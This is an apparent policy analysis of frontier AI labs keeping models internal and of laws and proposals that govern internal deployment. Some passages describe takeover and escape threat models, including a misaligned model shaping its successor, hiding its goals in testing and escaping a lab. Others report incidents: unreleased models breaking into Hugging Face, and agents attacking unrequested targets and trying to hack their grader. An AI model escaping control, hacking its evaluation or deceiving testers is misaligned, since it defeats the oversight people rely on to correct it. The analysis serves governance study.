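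The $8bn estimate is probably too high, because a lab without AI's help might accept slower progress instead of buying so much compute. It also covers all internal use, although a lab under a ceiling could still do research with the models it sells. If the best public model makes the lab's research 1.4 times as fast and an unreleased model makes it 1.5 times as fast, using the unreleased model instead saves 1.5² − 1.4² = 0.29 times the research compute budget, or about $1.9bn a quarter. This saving grows as the gap between the internal and public models widens.

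### Why labs might choose to sell less

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that labs might choose to sell less because a model can help build its successor. Each successor would be more valuable internally than the last, while selling it would take chips away from the lab's research and let rivals use the model for theirs. At some point the leading lab may gain more by keeping its best model than by selling it.

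Anthropic's accounts suggest that this point is still some way off. In the third quarter, it earned about $5 for every dollar of compute that served customers, so a dollar of compute moved to research would have to produce about $5 of benefit. This is an average, and the least profitable customers bring in less. But Anthropic also relies on sales to pay for almost all of its spending. Google has other businesses, so it could afford to reduce its sales sooner.

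If Stix and colleagues are right about the direction, labs will lose less from a ceiling over time and may not resume public releases when it ends. The employees who spoke to Axios were considering the same policy for a different reason, safety.

### The argument against delaying public release alone

The June 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying release can make AI more dangerous if development and internal use continue. Its main concern is that an AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, could take over the world.

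The argument begins with a cycle in which a lab uses a model internally to develop a more capable one, then releases the new model. If the new model is both able and inclined to take over, it does so after release. Otherwise, the lab uses it internally to build the next model.

The essay argues that a safety check just before release would come too late, even though the catastrophe happens after release. By then, a misaligned model with control over AI research could already have shaped its successor's goals and made it misaligned too. That successor might hide its goals during testing, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, or escape from the lab. Competition would also push the lab to release such a useful system. It would therefore be better to intervene before the lab uses a model to automate research.

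Delaying release also has drawbacks. If the public sees only older models, governments and voters have less time to understand what is coming, and only a few people have the strongest AI. Outside safety researchers cannot study or use the best models. According to the essay, giving access to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would miss most of the benefits of public release.

The essay recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If a model is close to fully automating AI research, the essay favors releasing it to the public before using it for research.

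Anthropic's November measures only partly follow this advice. They slow development, but staff can use a new model for research after 14 days, while the public has to wait until the classifiers improve. The gap between internal and public access could therefore widen even though Anthropic has limited internal use.

The essay applies the same criticism to several laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has the same requirements, and the European Union's AI Act has comparable ones. Making developers liable for harm could also delay releases without restricting internal use, because internal use rarely harms outsiders directly. However, a lab can prepare a report while it tests the model, so reporting rules probably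 add little delay compared with the nine weeks Anthropic held back Mythos after announcing it.

The argument is weaker if outsiders would not act on what they learned from public models. The essay makes its recommendation tentatively and acknowledges that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards limits on development and internal use.

### The case for delay

The most direct reason to delay public release is to prevent misuse. Criminals and hostile states can use a public model, and Anthropic paused its releases because it did not trust its classifiers to stop such users. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over one to five years is unclear, because public use also reveals what models can do and lets many more people work on defences.

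Defenders can use the same models that find software flaws to fix them, so blocking security questions hurts defenders as well as attackers. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without depriving many defenders of help. A lab with good biology classifiers therefore has less reason to withhold the whole model.

Delay can also give defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing was meant to do. A government could go further and ensure that defenders always had much stronger models than attackers. The essay treats this as a serious option but warns that it would be expensive and require great discipline. If a much stronger model then suddenly became public, society would be less prepared than if it had adapted to small improvements.

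The essay calls helping rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors can use a public model to automate their research, or train on its outputs. Both speed up AI development overall and shrink the leader's advantage. Labs can try to block these uses, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a rival's programming request may look much like any other customer's.

Delaying release does the most to reduce misuse and help defenders when the delay lasts weeks or months. A long delay is harder to justify without limits on internal use, because the lab can use the time to build still more dangerous models.

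### Proposals that act on internal use

#### A minimum share of computing power for customers

Under the AI Futures Project's minimums of 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, a lab could expand its capability work only by finding more customers. This would give it a strong reason to release models.

If Anthropic now uses 33 of 100 units of compute for customers, it could comply either by raising that to 70 or by cutting its total to 47. The cut would leave 14 units for all research, compared with 67 today. To attract twice as much use with the same models, Anthropic might have to halve its prices, judging by the demand estimate that Gan cites.

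The rule would also change the effect of a deployment ceiling. Without the rule, a lab that loses customers can give the chips they used to its researchers. If the rule applied and a lab already at the 70% limit lost customers using 10 units of compute, it would also have to cut research by about four units.

A lab could evade the rule by paying an outside company to generate training data with the lab's models and send it back. This would be research, but it would count as serving a customer. The lab could also train on records of its ordinary customers' use. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes banning labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data, and having auditors check the claimed uses.

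Labs might also disguise capability work as safety research. The forecasters would counter this by requiring labs to publish the results and most of the code, so that competitors would benefit from any capability work too. But labs might then avoid using their best methods in safety research, which would make it less relevant. The forecasters suggest starting with a requirement of about 5% and raising it to 25% if it produces useful safety work.

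#### A minimum age for models used in research

Under the same group's nine-month rule, a lab could not at first use a new model to automate research, so it would lose less by releasing the model and would want to start earning from it immediately. If there were also a deployment ceiling, the model could earn little from the public and do nothing for research, so the lab would have much less reason to build it.

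The rule slows a lab most when AI is improving fastest, because that is when a nine-month-old model is furthest behind the frontier. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development therefore have less reason to object to the rule.

Auditors would have to judge what counts as AI research. Ideally, labs could still use new models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but they could then pass off capability work as one of these. A lab might also keep improving an old model and claim that its age should count from the first version.

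#### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to impose a shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, labs could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

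The wait reduces the advantage of keeping a model internal, but it may end before the public gets a comparable model. The public got a Mythos-class model 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, so even a 90-day ban on using Mythos for research would have ended about two weeks before the public had access.

Labs could avoid the rule by improving their models in many small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, so the real effect could be much smaller. Researchers could also spend the wait preparing experiments to run as soon as it ended.

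Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström criticises him for not adopting the longer wait unilaterally, arguing that a company which may be endangering the world should slow down whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position makes commercial sense, because a lab would lose much less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

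#### Disclosure of internal models

Amodei also proposes that companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and that they publicly disclose serious incidents. The AI Futures Project suggests companies also share how they divide their compute and whether they have trained models to appear safer than they are.

Disclosure makes a large gap between a lab's internal and public models harder to hide, though it leaves the lab with just as many chips for research. Customers, employees or regulators might then press the lab to release a model or slow down. Disclosure could also encourage a race if a rival learned how far behind it was.

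A lab could evade disclosure by calling a strong model an unfinished research version or by withholding details as trade secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but outsiders cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary.

#### Caps on research and powers to stop training

A government could cap the compute labs use for AI research, or block training and deployment until a lab's safeguards catch up with its models. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking training, because labs would have to improve safety before continuing. Lifland prefers a cap on compute. A cap would reward labs for getting more progress from each chip but would not in itself reward them for making models safer.

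The main advantage of a cap over a risk limit is that it requires less judgment. Auditors can count chips and hours, although they still have to decide which work is research. A risk limit depends on how dangerous a model is, and experts disagree about that. Labs would pressure risk assessors to approve their models, and a government could use a disputed assessment to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project still considers risk limits better in principle, if assessors are competent and independent, because a lab could then move faster when it was safe.

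A lab could evade a cap by using chips that auditors did not know about. If a state such as California set the cap, the lab could also move research to data centres elsewhere, unless the law covered everything the company did. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, according to Lotz, so labs might face different limits in different states.

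## What overseers can see when models are not public

Someone outside the lab has to check that the lab obeys every limit on internal use. Most of what outsiders know about AI models comes from using them, so a ceiling that keeps the strongest models off the market also removes the easiest way to inspect them. How much regulators, researchers and the public can still learn depends on whether the lab keeps the model, a government buys it or the work moves abroad.

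### What a public release reveals

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a report on its own safety tests, and outsiders can check whether the model behaves as described. Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's reply both relied on such tests. Neither company could have run them if every lab had kept its best model internal.

Public deployment also produces signals that internal deployment does not: users find faults that testers miss, journalists report them, and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these signals reach regulators whether or not the company discloses anything.

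Staff inside a lab often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change company code or start training runs. Someone who tests the public version learns about the same underlying model, but not how it behaves with those permissions.

Outsiders sometimes learn about internal models only because something goes wrong, as when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An attack on another company is hard to keep secret, but outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents stayed within a lab's own network.

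### Which legal duties begin at release

Kwon and Casper examined how the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treated internal deployment as of January 2026. They found three gaps. It is often unclear whether a law applies to an internal model, assessments at fixed times miss models that keep changing, and regulators cannot find out for themselves which models a lab has. The table shows which duties begin only when a model is released.

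| Law | Begins at release | Also covers internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Detailed report on each model | High-level safety framework; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on each new model | Published safety framework; confidential risk summary every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public report on each new model | The same framework and summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration every two years |

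Under the two state laws, "release" means making a model available to any third party. Government agencies and selected partners are third parties, so limited external and government-only deployment would apparently trigger the public report, although labs may withhold some details on security grounds.

Both state laws also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A regulator could measure hours of use, the number of staff involved or the share of research that the model performs, and each measure would give a different date for when extensive use begins.

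Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model used only inside a lab depends on several of the Act's definitions. The Act applies to a general-purpose model once its developer places it on the market, which normally means offering it to customers. It also covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its explanatory passages treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that labs use internally in the EU, because a lab has to connect a model to tools and data before staff can work with it. They think the exemption for systems built only for scientific research should not protect a lab that uses AI to develop commercial models.

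If that reading is right, labs seem to owe the detailed report for internal models too, since the code ties the report to placing a model on the market. Yet for models that never leave the lab, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework. Until a court or regulator settles the question, labs have a reason to choose the reading that requires less of them. An American lab could also avoid the detailed report by letting only staff outside the EU use the model.

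Internal models are harder to assess at fixed times because labs change them more often. Customers who build on a public model expect it to stay stable, whereas a lab can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or make specialised copies. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a lab assesses in January and adjusts daily in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though no single change was big enough to require a new disclosure. In all three jurisdictions, the lab largely decides which changes are big enough to require one.

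The quarterly summaries reduce this problem but do not solve it. Anthropic's staff used a Mythos-class model for 15 weeks before the public could, so at least one quarterly deadline fell in that period. But the two state laws require summaries rather than test results, and provide no independent way to check them.

Regulators can sometimes demand more, but they have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its ban on unapproved deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A lab could ignore the law for years while using a powerful model internally, unless an employee reported it. New York can learn from its register which companies to watch, but not which models they have.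 By contrast, American drug companies have to show the FDA their trial plans before they test a drug on people, long before they can sell it.

Employees are an important source of information about models that are not public. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem outside their own job might not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions.

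### Evaluators and auditors inside labs

A lab can also give outsiders access voluntarily. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He wants governments to require the same of other frontier labs.

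An overseer who is present all the time can notice gradual changes that fixed assessments can miss. Amodei compares this arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to stay, whereas METR depends on Anthropic to grant it access.

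Embedded evaluators may also learn much more than they can tell the public. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's October assessment had to rely largely on METR's judgment, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a broader set of promises in the White House Accord, signed at the end of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

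The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

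The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, and the audits themselves have no deadline. Each company writes its own standards, and none of the December commitments requires it to publish the auditor's findings. The accord has one advantage over laws that apply only once a model is released, because a company's controls and auditor can cover models it never sells. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

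Government testing before release is less suited to internal models. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Such agreements may never require a test of a model that a lab does not plan to release. The public also cannot tell what the government's August evaluation framework requires, because the White House does not plan to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

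### When only the government has the model

A government-only model has no public users to complain and no independent researchers to test it. Even the lab that built it may know little about how the government uses it. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what defence staff ask Claude Gov, so an auditor at the company could examine the model but would learn almost nothing about its use.

Three kinds of official body could still examine models that are not public. One is inspectors general, watchdogs inside federal agencies who can read classified records. However, the defense secretary can stop an audit that touches on intelligence or operational plans, and the inspector general must then inform Congress. A president can also replace inspectors general. President Trump dismissed the Department of Defense's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

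The armed services and intelligence committees of Congress can request classified briefings and cut a programme's budget, but their members generally cannot tell the public what they learn. A briefing gives them only the agency's account, so to judge a model independently they would also need access to the model and technical staff with security clearances.

Courts can act only when someone sues, and people harmed by a secret use of AI may not know about it. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

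Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of Defense shows how much a court can uncover when a case goes ahead. The public learned from Judge Lin's order how Claude Gov works, but only because the company and its customer had a dispute. A lab that accepted all the government's terms would have no reason to sue.

Oversight is weaker still when the government is both customer and regulator. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, and the intelligence agencies he oversees use AI models. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, argued the Defense Department's case against Anthropic. Some of the officials who press labs to adopt safety controls therefore come from agencies that buy from those labs.

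This conflict of interest could lead officials to be lenient towards a lab whose model their agencies need, or to threaten to impose a safety measure to win better contract terms. Such a threat would resemble the pressure that the Center for American Progress sees in the June export controls. Leniency would be harder to detect, because the public would see no order, no lawsuit and no model.

### When the work is abroad

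Outsiders can learn more about a model that a lab offers in another country than about one it keeps internal. Foreign customers and researchers can test the product, and an American regulator could probably buy access to it. But the regulator would see less of the company itself, because it cannot easily inspect foreign offices, compel foreign staff to testify or verify an incident report.

A government can still learn something from the supply of chips when models are not public. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of this capacity. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several laws, would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days. A government that controls chip exports can find out where groups of that size are going. It can then identify who could train a frontier model, but not who has done so or what the model can do.

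American cloud companies can see which customers rent large clusters and for how long. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify foreign customers and report any that train very large models. Such a rule would cover a lab that moved abroad and kept renting American computing power, but not one that used a foreign cloud company or built its own data centre.

Export licensing can also inform the government, as the encryption reviews of the 1990s did, because applicants have to describe what they want to send and to whom. But a lab needs few further licences if it relocates after taking its technology abroad legally, or if it starts again with new staff and software, as RSA did. The home government would then depend on its intelligence agencies, whose findings researchers and the public would rarely see.

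Regulators have a stronger hold when the parent company is American. The accord's commitments apply to the company rather than a place, so an auditor could examine a signatory's work at a foreign subsidiary if the auditor's contract with the company allowed it. New York's law is narrower, covering only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

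If release is a poor trigger for legal duties, a law could base those duties on the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying frontier AI rules to any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their risky products change quickly.

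Ball and Ramakrishnan were mainly criticising laws that depend on how much compute a lab used to train a model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more computing power for each question, and the much smaller o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would almost certainly have excluded it.

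Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed runs or compute used to generate training data. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's most difficult example, a lab automates AI research by using a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor that needs too little compute to reach the threshold. If the lab keeps both models internal, a rule based on release would not cover the successor either.

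A company-based rule would cover that successor, because the lab's duties would not depend on any one model. Regulators could examine how the lab protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They could also see capability work before it produced a finished model, which matters most when a ceiling has led the lab to keep that work internal.

The approach helps less with the other two paths. A regulator could examine a lab that sells to the military, but not what the military does with the model. It could regulate a foreign subsidiary only while the parent had offices or assets at home, and the rule would not cover a new foreign company founded by former employees.

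Company size is also an imperfect sign of danger. A small group could steal or distil a powerful model without spending enough to attract regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to abolish other kinds of rules, and they leave open how strict the company's duties should be. Their strongest point is that a regulator at this stage mostly needs to find out what the risks are, and only five to ten American companies are large enough to matter.

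### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer's further duties depend on its size, measured by its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

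| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Public report when it deploys a model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Published safety framework; yearly audit; quarterly summary of risks from internal use; registration |
| Very large | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with a report at least every six months |

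The verifiers would have to cover internal use as well as released models, and the lab would have to give them unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. These requirements go much further than the state laws, which rely on the lab's own summaries. But labs would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first one got a licence, and the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it used all of that time, the requirement would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law.

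The size test has a serious flaw when models are not released, because a company counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A lab that raised billions of dollars, built a powerful model and sold nothing would not qualify. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need an audit, a safety framework or quarterly summaries. Counting a company as large if it exceeds either threshold would close this gap.

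#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1bn in damage. The model would have to help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Faster AI research would not by itself meet this definition, so the secretary could not use this power merely because a lab's internal models were pulling ahead of its public ones.

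An order would also cover later models that the lab trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs or weights. This would stop a lab from distilling a restricted model into a product. The order might not cover a successor if the restricted model had written code or designed experiments for it, since neither is necessarily training data.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the lab would get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. These terms would give labs far more certainty than Anthropic had during the June controls.

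Under this bill, a lab could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under these rules they could have begun and ended without any judge reviewing the evidence. The secretary also would not have to publish a provisional order that simply expired. A lab could request a hearing within the Commerce Department, but the decision could take 30 days.

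A lab that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10m a day for each violation, about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more.

#### Government and foreign use under the bill

The bill is much weaker on government-only models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the secretary could not base an order on a lawful military use. A lab that supplied a model under national security secrecy could postpone its public report until it deployed the model without that secrecy. The Commerce Department would receive the report immediately, but the public might never see it.

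An order could also apply only to certain people or purposes. The secretary could therefore bar a model from public sale but leave government agencies free to use it, which would make it government-only by law. Under the bill, its emergency process is the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still give a different reason, such as espionage, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June.

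Orders would bind a developer's affiliates and successors, so a lab could not escape an order by transferring a model to a foreign subsidiary. Enforcing the order against people and computers abroad would be harder, particularly if the parent company had also left the country.

### Proposals to block releases

Two other drafts focus on release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate negotiations on a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking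 reasonable steps.

Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1bn in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

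As reported, the power to block in both drafts is a ceiling on deployment, so a lab could keep using a blocked model for research. This would be true even if the government blocked the model because it might escape human control, which can happen before release. The Senate's duty of care might cover internal use, depending on how the bill defines a product. Neither report mentions a rule for models that only the government uses. A block on release could stop any lab, American or foreign, from selling a model in the United States, but it would give officials little information about work abroad.

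The Hugging Face break-in prompted at least one attempt to close this gap. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Such rules would apply inside the lab, where the danger from an internal model begins, whether or not the lab planned to sell the model.

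Congress has moved slowly. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote on a bill would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

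A federal law could reduce what governments know about internal models. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would replace the states' quarterly summaries with a federal version, which state attorneys general could request. If the Senate draft overrode the state laws without a similar requirement, labs could stop sending regulators the only routine reports on internal use that American law now requires.
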